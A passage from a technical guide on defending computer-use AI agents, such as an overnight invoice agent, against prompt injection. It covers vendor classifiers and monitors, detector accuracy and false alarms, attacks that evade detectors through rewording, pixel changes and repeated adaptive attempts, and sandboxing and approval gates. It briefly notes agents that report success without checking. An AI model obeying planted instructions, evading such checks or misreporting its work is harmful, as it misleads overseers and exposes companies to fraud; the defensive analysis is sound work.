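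A developer who relied on the 2025 wording for a pause before each risky action should therefore build that pause into the application. The approval gate described earlier would hold a payment whether or not Claude noticed anything suspicious.

### Claude in Chrome's two classifiers

Anthropic's browser extension uses one classifier to check incoming content for injections and another to check each action before Claude performs it. When either flags a risk, the extension blocks the action or pauses it for the user's approval.

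The two classifiers can catch different attacks. An email that reads "Our bank details have changed, please update your records" looks like ordinary business mail, so the content classifier might miss it, but the action classifier could still flag the attempt to replace a supplier's stored account number. With the survey email, the action classifier might classify opening a link as normal, while the content classifier could detect the instruction that led to it.

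A second classifier may add less protection than its own accuracy suggests, because the attacks that get past one may also tend to get past the other. Suppose, hypothetically, that the content classifier missed 10% of attacks and the action classifier missed 20%. If their misses were independent, 2% of attacks would get past both, but if their misses overlapped, the figure could be as high as 10%. A forged invoice with a false account number might get past both, because it contains no instruction and the clerk did ask the agent to pay invoices.

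Anthropic's safety guide is unclear about when the action check runs. One passage says that a classifier checks every action, but another describes this screening as part of the "Automatically approve" mode, and the permissions guide describes a mode that doesn't include it. A user who switches modes therefore can't assume that both checks still apply.

The automatic action check can also use the latest screenshot, and Anthropic may keep a copy of that screenshot. In the clerk's case, it could show suppliers' bank details. Anthropic's guide to its computer-use tool for developers doesn't describe a check like this on actions.

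### How accurate Operator's monitor was

In January 2025, OpenAI published unusually specific results for Operator's monitor, but they are too old to show how accurate OpenAI's current checks are.

The monitor achieved 99% recall and 90% precision on a test set that OpenAI built from its testers' 77 injection attempts. It missed one attempt, which OpenAI considered borderline and which hadn't misled Operator. With only 77 attempts, the true recall on similar attacks could plausibly have been as low as 93%.

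The monitor raised 46 false alarms on 13,704 harmless screens, a false-positive rate of 0.34%. OpenAI must have used a different set of harmless screens to calculate the 90% precision. The monitor caught 76 attacks, so with 46 false alarms its precision would have been 76 ÷ 122, or about 62%. A precision of 90% implies only about eight false alarms.

After testers discovered new attacks in one session, OpenAI raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in a day. This shows an advantage of a separate detector, because OpenAI could update it without retraining the agent. OpenAI didn't say whether it measured the improvement on the same attacks it used for the update. If it did, the result shows that OpenAI could fix known gaps quickly, but not that the monitor had become better at catching unseen attacks. The system card also doesn't give the false-positive rate before and after the change,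 so the extra recall may have come with more false alarms.

### How false alarms add up

A false-positive rate of 0.34% sounds negligible, but an agent takes many screenshots. If *f* is the false-positive rate and *n* is the number of harmless screens in a run, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ,

assuming that the alarms are independent.

| Harmless screens in the run | At 0.34%, as for Operator | At 1%, as in Liu's comparison | At 5%, as in *SnapGuard* |
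|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 10% | 40% |
| 50 | 15% | 39% | 92% |
| 100 | 29% | 63% | 99% |
| 200 | 49% | 87% | Over 99.9% |

If the invoice agent takes 1,000 screenshots over five nights, it averages 200 a night. Even at Operator's low false-positive rate, a detector that paused the agent on every flag would needlessly interrupt about half of those nights. At a 5% rate, it would interrupt nearly every night, so a threshold that seems cautious in a research paper could make the agent useless for overnight work.

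False alarms probably aren't independent. An odd-looking email that triggers the detector in one screenshot will probably trigger it again in the next. Clustered alarms affect fewer runs than independent ones would, but they can stop the same run repeatedly.

In Liu's results, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless tool outputs, and tasks averaged about 3.5 outputs each. If the false alarms had been independent and every task the same length, about 71% of tasks would have had at least one. The actual figure was 59.8%. Some of the difference comes from variation in task length, and false alarms clustering in the same tasks also lowered the figure a little, but the detector would still have stopped most tasks.

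### Why most flags can be wrong

In the earlier example, precision fell from 75% to about 23% when attacks became rarer, and it can fall much further. If one screen in 10,000 contains an injection and the detector has the recall and false-positive rate OpenAI reported for Operator, then among a million screens it flags 99 of the 100 that contain injections. It also flags about 3,360 of the 999,900 harmless screens, so only 99 of roughly 3,460 flags are correct, or about 3%.

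In general, if *r* is recall and *b* is the share of screens that are hostile, then

precision = *r* × *b* ÷ [*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)].

For 90% of the flags to be correct in this example, the detector could make only about one false alarm per 91,000 harmless screens. Raising recall from 99% to 100% would barely change precision.

At 1,000 screens a week, the clerk would see about 34 false alarms and one real attack every ten weeks. A person who has dismissed 34 warnings may well dismiss the next one, for the same reasons that people stop reading permission requests. The application can make a real attack easier to recognize by showing the suspicious sentence and the email it came from instead of a general warning.

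A detector with 3% precision can still be worth having. A flag raises the chance that a screen is hostile from 0.01% to about 3%, nearly 300 times as high. If each false alarm takes a dollar's worth of the clerk's time, as in the earlier payment example, catching one attack costs about 34 dollars. That is worth spending if the attack would otherwise have cost the company a 2,000-dollar payment, but not if the clerk dismisses the real warning or the agent would have ignored the instruction anyway.

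The one-in-10,000 rate is an assumption, but data from a deployed browser agent also suggest that correct flags can be a small minority. To build their benchmark, Chen and colleagues collected about 603,000 pages flagged by the agent's classifier, along with other pages that matched suspicious text patterns. After removing duplicates, they had three AI models judge each page twice and kept the pages judged to be real injections in at least four of the six votes. Only 58,036 of about 1.09 million pages (5.3%) qualified.

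Even if the classifier had flagged all of those pages, at most about 11% of its flags would have been correct by this standard. The agent's developers may have deliberately set the classifier to flag loosely, and the judging models can also make mistakes.

### Independent tests on screenshots

*WAInjectBench* and *BrowseSafe++* test detectors on images, but not the monitors that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run in their own products. For example, testing Claude Haiku 4.5 with a written instruction to look for injections doesn't measure how well Anthropic's classifiers detect them.

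Liu and colleagues tested image detectors on 2,022 malicious images and 948 harmless ones. Among the individual detectors, GPT-4o had the best balance between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms. It caught 94% of the *VPI-Bench* screenshots with malicious pop-ups, emails or messages, and 93% of those with malicious forum posts or issue reports. It flagged about two of 722 harmless screenshots.

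However, it caught none of the 500 screenshots in which attackers had changed pixels in ways people can't easily see. All the image detectors together caught only 13%. This attack requires detailed access to the agent's model, so it is harder to carry out when the developer keeps the model's internals private.

Combining detectors raised recall but brought more false alarms. When any one of five image detectors could raise a flag, they caught every screenshot with a malicious post or issue report, but flagged 17% of harmless screenshots. When a majority had to agree, they flagged no harmless images but caught only about 1% of attacks on average.

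Chen and colleagues had a larger and more recent collection. Most of its injections came from real webpages that a browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. Each malicious page in the test was paired with a harmless one, so half the pages contained an injection, and recall can be calculated from the published accuracy and false-positive rates.

| Detector reading full-page screenshots | Approximate recall | False-positive rate |
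|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard, trained for this task | 93% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 28.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64% | 33.8% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 23% | 12.5% |

The best detector is the researchers' own, which has an advantage because they trained it on other examples from the same collection. Even so, its false-positive rate is 6.1%, which would give an agent a 96% chance of at least one false alarm in 50 harmless screens. The harmless pages may be harder to classify than average, because they are copies of pages that had attracted attackers and often contain legitimate instructions, so the clerk's accounting program might trigger fewer false alarms.

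The other models in the table are mostly small and inexpensive. The researchers tested larger models only on the text of webpages. In that test, GPT-6 Astra had the best balance of recall and precision among the general models, but it flagged about 14% to 15% of harmless pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged about 4% to 5% but missed more attacks. BrowseSafe-Guard's text version flagged 1.4% of harmless pages when it read their underlying code, so an application that can read a page directly may do better than one that has only a screenshot.

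A trained detector can also be much cheaper. Chen and colleagues estimated that their text version costs about 18 cents per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the most capable general models. Even the higher price might be acceptable for the invoice agent's 1,000 screens a week, but a service that runs thousands of agents has a strong reason to use a small detector.

A classifier that reads a page in more than one format can catch attacks it would miss in a single format. GPT-OSS 20B, a small OpenAI model, caught 74% of attacks in its best single text format and 88% when a flag in any of three formats counted. Each extra format also adds a chance of a false alarm, so a developer has to measure both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate for the combination.

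### Attackers who adapt

Most of these tests use fixed attacks, while a real attacker can change the wording after an attack fails. When Liu and colleagues rewrote a set of malicious posts by hand to make the instructions less explicit but keep their purpose, the recall of their best text detector fell from 70% to 36%. The detector had apparently relied on wording that sounds like a direct command, which a polite email from a supplier might not contain.

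Chen and colleagues automated the process with a program that tried up to 64 versions of each attack, using the agent's response to guide the next attempt. The original injections succeeded on at most 4% of tasks against seven models. After the revisions, success rates ranged from 31% to 95%, depending on the model. These figures measure how often the attacks misled the agents, not how often they escaped a detector, but they suggest that a test of known attacks can greatly underestimate what a persistent attacker can do.

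Repeated attempts can get past even a detector with high recall. If it catches 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 64 attempts has a 47% chance of getting at least one past it. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure could do better. The agent may still not follow an instruction that gets past the detector.

The defender can adapt too, as OpenAI did when it updated Operator's monitor in a day. But someone has to discover a new attack before the provider can add it to the detector. An attacker who uses new wording on only a few companies may finish before that happens, and is less likely to get caught than one who sends it to thousands of mailboxes.

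## What is lost when the checks are switched off

A detector protects a company only while it is running and something acts on its warnings. A developer can turn it off on purpose, but a company can also lose its protection by keeping a default setting or copying sample code.

### How the protection disappears

Anthropic turns its classifiers on by default for its computer-use tool. As of September 2026, a customer who wanted them off had to contact Anthropic support. Anthropic doesn't specify in its guide whether the change applies to one application or the customer's whole account. If the invoice agent shares an account with an agent that browses the open web, the company running it should find out before requesting the change, because both agents might lose their protection.

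As of May 2026, Anthropic didn't charge for the classifiers, and they add almost no delay, so the only benefit of turning them off is fewer interruptions.

Google's injection detection is off until the developer sets `enable_prompt_injection_detection` to true, and it requires Gemini 3.5 Flash or a later model. The shortest sample in Google's guide omits the setting, so a developer who starts from it has no detection. A longer sample includes the setting in every request to the model. Developers should do the same, because the first screenshot of an invoice run may show an empty desktop, and the supplier's email may appear only in a later screenshot.

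Google's confirmation policies are on by default, and developers can disable them one by one. In Google's example, a developer disables `data_modification` so that the agent can archive old log files. That policy also covers data sharing and deletion. If the invoice company disabled it to stop questions about draft payments, the agent might also stop asking before it deletes files. The separate policy for payments would stay on.

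An application can also acknowledge OpenAI's warnings without asking anyone. Steel's starter code does this by default in all four of its languages. A developer can change one setting in the TypeScript and Python versions so that a warning raises an error, but has to rewrite that part of the code in the Rust and Go versions. Steel warns against automatic acknowledgement in real deployments, but the developer still has to build the step that asks a person.

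A developer may also remove the check while fixing what looks like a bug. In the forum thread *Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check*, a developer whose program kept failing asked how to have the agent "ignore it and continue with his actions". The developer then got a warning that OpenAI had detected instructions that might cause "malicious or unauthorized actions". Sending the acknowledgement automatically would have cleared both messages, including the one that may have been caused by an attack.

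| Protection | Default | How a company loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's injection classifiers | On | It asks support to turn them off, or its developer builds custom tools |
| Google's injection detection | Off | Its developer never turns it on, or uses an older model |
| Google's confirmation policies | On | Its developer disables them by name, though some questions may still appear |
| OpenAI's safety warnings | OpenAI sends them when it detects a problem | Its application acknowledges them automatically |

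### Where the coverage is unclear

Anthropic's prompt-injection classifiers don't cover custom screenshot and click tools. In May 2026, the company invited developers who use such tools to fill in a form if they wanted the protection, but didn't say when it would be available. A developer might choose custom tools for reasons unrelated to security, such as already having a remote-desktop product, and never learn that this removed a safeguard.

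The classifiers may also miss text that Claude reads by running commands. In Anthropic's quick-start example, Claude has a tool called bash, which runs text commands. Claude could use it to read a folder of supplier PDFs without opening them on the screen. Anthropic states that the classifiers scan "what the tools return, such as screenshots", but doesn't specify whether that includes text from bash. Until Anthropic clarifies this, a developer should assume that the classifiers don't scan it.

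OpenAI recommends scripts for GPT-6 Astra, but in Steel's samples, OpenAI's warnings arrive inside requests from its computer tool. A developer who replaces those requests with scripts should test whether the warnings still arrive.

Companies can also buy Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. In its guide, Anthropic notes that some of these platforms offer only older versions of the computer-use tool, but it doesn't say whether the classifiers run on all of them. A company that uses one of these platforms should ask for a written answer.

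### The case for turning the classifiers off

If a classifier makes the agent ask a question at seven in the evening, after the clerk has gone home, the agent may enter no more invoices that night. At Operator's rate, false alarms would interrupt about half of all nights if the detector paused the agent on every flag. The company would lose work every week to guard against an attack that might never happen.

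If a developer tries to solve this by having the application answer "yes" to every question, the result can be worse than having no classifier. Suppose a flag leads Claude to ask whether the survey request came from the user, and the application replies that it did. Without the classifier, Claude might have ignored the email, but now the company's software has confirmed the attacker's instruction. A company that can't provide a real answer is better off opting out of the classifier than giving a false one.

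Some agents also work where no outsider can plant a prompt injection. If the company tested a new version of its accounting program on an isolated computer, using invoices its own staff invented, every classifier flag would be a false alarm. Anthropic suggests using its tool for automated software testing in trusted environments, although its reason is that the agent is slow.

However, even a program the company owns can be unsafe. The real accounting program displays supplier names, invoice descriptions and payment notes that outsiders wrote. Before opting out, the company should find out who can put text on the screen. For the invoice agent, that is anyone who can email the company.

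Even with the classifiers on, releasing supplier payments overnight with nobody watching goes against Anthropic's and Google's advice. Anthropic advises against using Claude without human oversight for tasks that involve sensitive user information. Google recommends avoiding its tool for critical decisions, sensitive data and actions where serious errors can't be corrected.

### The flag, the second look, the decision and the record

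Suppose the survey email is on the screen at two in the morning and the company has turned off Anthropic's classifiers. Claude may still ignore the email because Anthropic trained it to resist such instructions, but no flag will mark the screenshot as suspicious and prompt Claude to check whether the request came from the clerk.

The clerk's decision is a separate protection from the classifiers, and it is missing when the clerk is asleep, even if the classifiers are on. If the clerk is at the desk, turning the classifiers off removes only the confirmation requests they would have triggered. The application's own approval gate can still hold a payment.

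The company also loses a record of which screenshot looked suspicious. Even with the classifiers on, that record may be only what Claude writes about the email, because Anthropic's guide describes no field that tells the application when a screenshot is flagged. The company can save the screenshots and run another detector on them in the morning. This may reveal the attack before the next run, though it won't recover a payment.

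| Setup | Flag | Model's second look | Person's decision about the suspicious text | Record of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers on, nobody present | Yes | Yes | No | What Claude writes |
| Anthropic's classifiers off, clerk present | No | No | Only if Claude asks unprompted | None |
| OpenAI's warning, acknowledged automatically | Yes | Unclear | No | Only if the application saves it |

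In the last setup, the application ignores the warning it receives before clicking. It could instead end the run, which doesn't require a person. Google's detector already works this way. Steel's TypeScript and Python samples come close when the developer turns off automatic acknowledgement, because the warning then raises an error.

Suppose a detector catches 60% of planted instructions, and an agent without the detector follows 7% of those it reads. If every flag ends the run, and the agent is no more likely to follow the instructions the detector misses than the ones it catches, adding the detector lowers the attack success rate from 7% to 2.8%. When a flag ends a run, the company loses the rest of that night's work, which the clerk can finish in the morning.

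### Attack success with and without Anthropic's probes

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 provides the most direct evidence of what a customer loses by opting out. Anthropic used Shade, a tool from the security firm Gray Swan that refines its attacks based on how models respond. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 computer-use scenarios. Anthropic measured the results with and without its probes, which, going by the name, are probably similar to the classifiers customers can turn off.

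In the table, "thinking" means the model reasons in writing before it acts. A scenario counts as broken if at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded.

| Model | Successful attempts, probes off | Successful attempts, probes on | Scenarios broken, probes off | Scenarios broken, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, thinking | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Opus 5, no thinking | 0.39% | 0.43% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
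| Mythos 5, thinking | 0.82% | 0.46% | 4 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Sonnet 5, thinking | 2.25% | 1.46% | 4 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Sonnet 5, no thinking | 6.04% | 3.82% | 7 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Opus 4.8, thinking | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Opus 4.8, no thinking | 6.21% | 3.75% | 9 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

Across all seven rows, these percentages correspond to about 655 successful attempts without probes and 428 with them, so the probes stopped roughly a third. But 33 of 98 scenarios were broken both with and without probes. The probes make a single email less likely to succeed, but an attacker who can make 200 attempts and refine them eventually succeeds in just as many scenarios.

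The choice of model mattered much more than the probes. Attacks succeeded 0.54% of the time against Opus 5 with thinking and no probes, about a tenth of the 5.11% rate against Opus 4.8 with thinking and probes. A company that turns off the probes while moving to a better model may therefore end up safer than before, though keeping them would make it safer still.

It isn't clear how much the probes helped Opus 5. With thinking, successful attack attempts fell from 15 to 7, all in one scenario, and a change that small could be chance. Without thinking, they rose from 11 to 12, which Anthropic attributes to noise. The evidence is stronger for Opus 4.8, where successful attempts with thinking fell from 200 to 143. Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5, whose results may differ.

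Anthropic doesn't explain how it counted runs in which Claude stopped to ask a question. If it counted them as failed attacks, some of the benefit came from interruptions that would have lost the company a night's work. The results also don't include runs in which a person approved or refused actions, so they don't measure what a company loses when it removes its confirmations.

### When a second check covers actions

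Probes reduced attack success more in Anthropic's coding tests than in its computer-use tests. With thinking, they cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 by about 70% in coding, from 7.03% to 2.09%, compared with 28% in computer use. Planted text may be harder to detect in a screenshot. The attacks also differed, because Shade refined them against earlier models for the coding tests but directly on the test scenarios for computer use.

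Anthropic got its best results by adding a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions. It tested this combination, called auto mode, in 129 browser environments chosen so that the agent was certain to see the attack. Professional testers supplied the attacks and got ten attempts in each environment.

| Model, with thinking | Successful attempts without safeguards | Successful attempts with auto mode |
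|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |

The true success rate could still be about 0.2% despite there being no successes in 1,290 attempts, even if the attempts were independent. Anthropic didn't report results for the probes alone in this test, so the table doesn't show how much the action classifier contributed. But the combination reduced successful attacks far more than the probes did on the desktop.

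The invoice company can't assume that keeping the default classifiers on gives it the protection shown in this table, because Anthropic's guide to the computer-use tool doesn't describe any such check on actions.

Mythos 5's results also show why a company shouldn't apply one test's result to another kind of work. Without safeguards, attacks on the model succeeded in 0.82% of attempts on the desktop and 29.7% in the browser. The desktop figure alone would have been misleading about the model, though the gap doesn't prove that browsers are more dangerous, because the two tests used different attackers and scenarios.

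### Earlier results and other developers' models

Attacks on computer-use agents succeeded much more often a few months earlier. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a single attempt against the model on a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These last two rates match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so the test was probably similar to the one for Opus 5. For Opus 4.6, safeguards did seem to protect some scenarios against a persistent attacker.

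How much protection is lost by switching off the safeguards depends on how well they work. Anthropic compared two generations of them in browser tests that gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment. The attack success rate for Opus 4.5 was 8.0% without safeguards, 7.6% with the older ones and 1.4% with the improved ones. For Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 13.8%, 10.8% and 1.9%. A company that opted out because the older safeguards did little may now be giving up much more protection, so it should review the decision whenever the provider updates them.

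The drop in Operator's susceptibility to prompt injection from 62% to 23% in January 2025 reflects instructions and training, not the separate monitor. With written instructions alone, OpenAI measured 47%. OpenAI then reviewed the cases that remained at 23% by hand and considered only one truly concerning, which the monitor caught.

Anthropic also compared its models with other developers' models on a benchmark of planted instructions from a red-teaming competition, in which people try to break AI systems. The attacker had up to 15 attempts, and the rates below are the chances that at least one succeeded.

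| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 43.9% |

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison, and the ranking might change with attacks from another source. The comparison still suggests that a company should be more reluctant to give up a detector when its agent uses one of the weaker models. But the results don't show how much a detector from OpenAI or Google would have helped.

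### How a small success rate grows

A small attack success rate adds up over many planted instructions, just as false alarms add up over many screenshots. If *p* is the chance that one instruction succeeds and *n* is the number the agent reads, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose one planted instruction a week reaches the invoice agent, or about 50 a year. At the rates for Opus 5 with thinking, the formula gives a 24% chance of at least one successful attack in a year without probes and a 12% chance with them.

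The formula assumes that every attempt has the same, independent chance of success, and the Opus 5 results contradict this. In each of 13 scenarios, all 200 attempts failed. In the one remaining scenario, 15 of 200 succeeded (7.5%), so the overall average of 0.54% doesn't describe any of the scenarios.

A better estimate for these results comes from assuming that a deployment is equally likely to resemble any of the 14 scenarios. Without probes, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is then (1/14) × [1 − (1 − 0.075)ⁿ]. With probes, 7 of the 200 attempts in the weak scenario succeeded, so 0.035 replaces 0.075 in the formula.

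| Planted instructions read | Simple formula, probes off | One weak scenario in 14, probes off | Simple formula, probes on | One weak scenario in 14, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| 50 | 24% | 7% | 12% | 6% |
| 200 | 66% | 7% | 39% | 7% |

Without probes, the simple formula predicts that 200 attempts will succeed at least once in about two-thirds of scenarios, but Anthropic found a success in only one of 14. The better estimate never rises above 7%, because more attempts don't help where the attack can't work. The other 13 scenarios may still not be completely safe, since 200 failures don't rule out a 1% success rate.

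The simple formula can also underestimate the risk. If the invoice agent resembles the weak scenario, the chance of a successful attack within 10 attempts is about 54% without probes and 30% with them. The formula, which uses the average rate, would give 5% and 2%. A company can't tell from the published average which kind of deployment it has, so it needs to test its own.

Results for other models show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time in a Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5. The table compares the formula's predictions with measured rates from that test and from Anthropic's comparison of developers. Neither set of results is specifically about desktop use.

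| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates the risk in every row, and its error for Opus 4.5 is larger at 100 attempts than at 10. It is most useful for showing that the rate for one attempt understates the risk of many. To estimate that risk, a company should use a rate measured at close to the number of attempts it expects.

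### Why these rates don't show how often real attacks happen

An attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that succeed. To estimate how many attacks will succeed in a year, the invoice company would also need to know how many planted instructions its agent will read, which none of these tests measures.

The test attackers also have advantages that most real attackers lack. Anthropic calls its test conditions "deliberately permissive" because the attacker optimizes against the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target company has set up its agent, and repeated attempts, such as 200 strange emails from one supplier, make detection more likely.

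However, an attacker could profit from a low success rate by targeting many companies. If an attacker sent one email to each of 10,000 companies with similar agents and 0.54% of the attempts succeeded, the attack would work against 54 companies, even though the risk to each was small. Real attackers may also find methods that the testers didn't try.

An attack that succeeds in a test might not cause a financial loss in practice, because the invoice company's approval gate could still stop the resulting payment. But if the attacker wanted supplier data and no rule required approval before the agent revealed it, the agent could leak the data before anyone was asked to approve anything.

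### When keeping the classifier is worth it

With these limits in mind, a company can still calculate what would justify keeping a classifier. Let *Δ* be the amount by which the classifier lowers the attack success rate, and *H* the loss from one successful attack. As before, *f* is the false-positive rate, *b* the share of screens that contain a planted instruction, and *c* the cost of a false alarm. If each planted instruction appears on one screen, the classifier is worth keeping when

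*Δ* × *H* > *c* × *f* × (1 − *b*) ÷ *b*.

For each planted instruction, the left side is the loss the classifier prevents and the right side is the cost of its false alarms. In the earlier example, with one hostile screen in 10,000, the classifier raised about 34 false alarms per attack, which together cost $34.

For Opus 4.8 with thinking, the probes lowered the attack success rate by about two percentage points, so they would be worth keeping if a successful attack cost more than about $1,700. For Opus 5 with thinking, they lowered it by only 0.29 points, which raises that threshold to about $12,000. This is a serious argument for opting out, because it suggests that a classifier becomes less valuable as the model improves.

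The calculation combines the false-positive rate of OpenAI's old monitor with success rates for Anthropic's models, so it can't settle the question for any real product. The result also depends heavily on what a false alarm costs. If each one ended a night's work and cost $50, the loss needed to justify the probes for Opus 5 would be nearly $600,000. If Claude instead checked the clerk's request and continued, a false alarm would cost almost nothing, and even a small reduction in successful attacks would justify keeping the probes.

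Before it contacts support, a company can run the agent on ordinary invoices for a few weeks and count how often it stops unnecessarily. It should also estimate the loss from the worst action the agent can take, not from a typical payment. For example, if an attacker replaced a supplier's stored bank details, every later payment to that supplier would go to the wrong account until someone noticed.

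## Safeguards for agents that run with nobody watching

After the clerk goes home, the invoice agent can still misread an amount or follow a planted instruction, and nobody is there to refuse the resulting action. The company can partly compensate by restricting what the agent can reach and do. It can also hold risky steps until morning or have another program check them.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

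An isolated machine is a virtual machine or container, meaning software that behaves like a separate computer. In one of OpenAI's sample set-ups, the container can't reach the internet or the computer it runs on, and it discards its files when it stops. If a planted instruction made the agent delete everything there, the developer could start a new container. But isolation doesn't protect the mailbox or the accounting program, because the invoice agent needs to reach them to do its job.

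Anthropic calls isolation "safe but high-maintenance" for its coding agent, because a developer has to configure each new capability. OpenAI tells developers to run any scripts the agent writes separately from the program that holds the company's OpenAI credentials, so that the scripts can't read them.

A list of permitted sites stops the agent from going anywhere else. OpenAI recommends blocking everything that isn't on the list, and Google considers a list of permitted sites safer than a list of forbidden ones. If the list contained only the mail service and the accounting program, the agent couldn't open the survey from the supplier's email. It also couldn't open a genuine supplier's portal until someone added it. The list doesn't help when the danger is on a permitted site. The mailbox displays whatever strangers send, and an agent that can send email can leak supplier data without visiting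 another site.

The strongest limit for the invoice agent is probably an account that can save draft payments but can't release them, delete records or change a supplier's stored bank details. Even a fully hijacked agent couldn't send money from that account, whether it used a click, a keyboard shortcut or a script. Anthropic similarly advises withholding the email program from an agent that doesn't need to send email. The invoice agent has to read email, so it needs read-only access. The accounting program has to offer such restricted accounts, and someone still has to release the payments and could release a bad draft.

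OpenAI advises developers to keep passwords out of page text and screenshots. Anthropic shows developers how to put a username and password in the instructions to Claude. This lets Claude log in by itself, but it could also type the password into a fake login page. Having the application log in before it takes the first screenshot is safer, because the agent can then use the account without knowing the password. A hijacked agent can still do anything the account allows.

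An agent that reads the company's main mailbox might get into accounts whose passwords it never had, because many websites email password-reset links and one-time codes. Giving it a separate mailbox for invoices would remove most of that risk.

### Limiting the run and checking the result

A step limit ends a run that isn't making progress. Anthropic's sample loop stops after 10 rounds by default, mainly to prevent unexpected charges. Google's stops after five, and OpenAI's parcel-pickup program makes at most six requests to the model. These are demonstrations, and an agent processing invoices overnight would need a much higher limit.

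A limit on rounds does little to reduce harm, because the agent can release a payment with one click, or many with one script. The company should also cap the quantities it cares about, such as the number of drafts in a night and their total value. A cap set too low will stop the agent on a busy month-end night.

The application also has to check why a run ended. In Anthropic's sample, the function returns the conversation history in the same way whether Claude finished or reached the limit, so the program that called it has to inspect the history to determine which happened. OpenAI's script-based sample raises an error at its limit, which is harder to overlook.

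An independent check examines the result instead of the agent's report. In one of OpenAI's desktop samples, the agent types a dispatch note in an editor and saves it, and the program then reads the saved file. The program won't start if the note is already there, because a note left over from an earlier run would pass the check. A check on the invoice application could go wrong in this way if it counted last night's drafts as tonight's.

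Such checks catch an agent that stops halfway and reports success. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking. The application needs another source for the right answer, such as a second program that extracts the amounts from the invoices. It also has to run the check before anyone releases the drafts, because a later check can only report the loss.

### Offering the agent fewer choices

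In OpenAI's software kit, the driver, which is the code that reads the screen and performs the actions, can offer the model a short list of named controls instead of the whole screen. If the list for the accounting program contains "Save draft" but not "Release", the model cannot request a click on "Release". A permission rule would have to recognize the forbidden click each time.

OpenAI's dispatch-note sample applies the same idea to a desktop program. Its driver accepts only the text of the note and the commands to select all and save. It also brings the editor to the front before every action so that keystrokes don't go to another window.

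Someone has to write a driver for each program and update it when the program changes. The agent also loses much of its ability to deal with surprises, which is a large part of the reason for using a computer-use agent. And it can still enter a wrong value in a field it is permitted to fill in, such as an attacker's number in the account-number field.

OpenAI's Decisions interface narrows the model's choice further. The application lists every allowed action in full detail, and the model only picks one. In OpenAI's example, the options are to send a message to billing, send it to technical support, or have someone review it. The application then approves and performs the chosen action and checks the result. If the page changes in the meantime, the application discards the options.

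For an invoice whose data the application has already extracted, the options might be "save this draft", "mark as duplicate" and "leave for the clerk". Planted text can't add a fourth option, but it can still influence the choice, for example by getting a genuine invoice marked as a duplicate, so the supplier goes unpaid. Choosing from a fixed list also can't help with a step whose details nobody knows in advance, such as reading the amount on an unfamiliar invoice.

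### Plans written before the agent reads the screen

A more ambitious design splits the agent between two models. The planner receives the clerk's request but has no access to the screen. The second model reads the screen and supplies only the information the planner specifies, and it can't choose actions. CaMeL, a 2025 system for agents that use text-based tools, uses this design. Its planner writes the complete plan first, and ordinary software then carries it out.

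Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to computer use. The difficulty is that the planner can't look at the screen when something unexpected appears, so it has to anticipate every case. For the invoice agent, part of a plan might run as follows:

1. Ask the screen-reading model to describe the screen.
2. Check whether the description matches "the invoice form is open".
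3. If it does, ask where the amount field is and click there. If it doesn't, open the form and check again.

A planted instruction such as "release all payments" can't add a step, because the planner has already finished. But planning in advance makes the plans very long. They averaged 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for CaMeL's plans in a benchmark of text-based tools.

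Foerster and colleagues report that the design retains up to 57% of the performance of a leading model, based on 109 tasks that an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the protection. With the protection, the agent completed 62 of these tasks in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on the first attempt. The first-attempt figure matters more for invoices, because with several attempts the company would need to tell which one had worked, and failed ones could leave stray drafts behind. The protected agent also used 1.88 times as many tokens.

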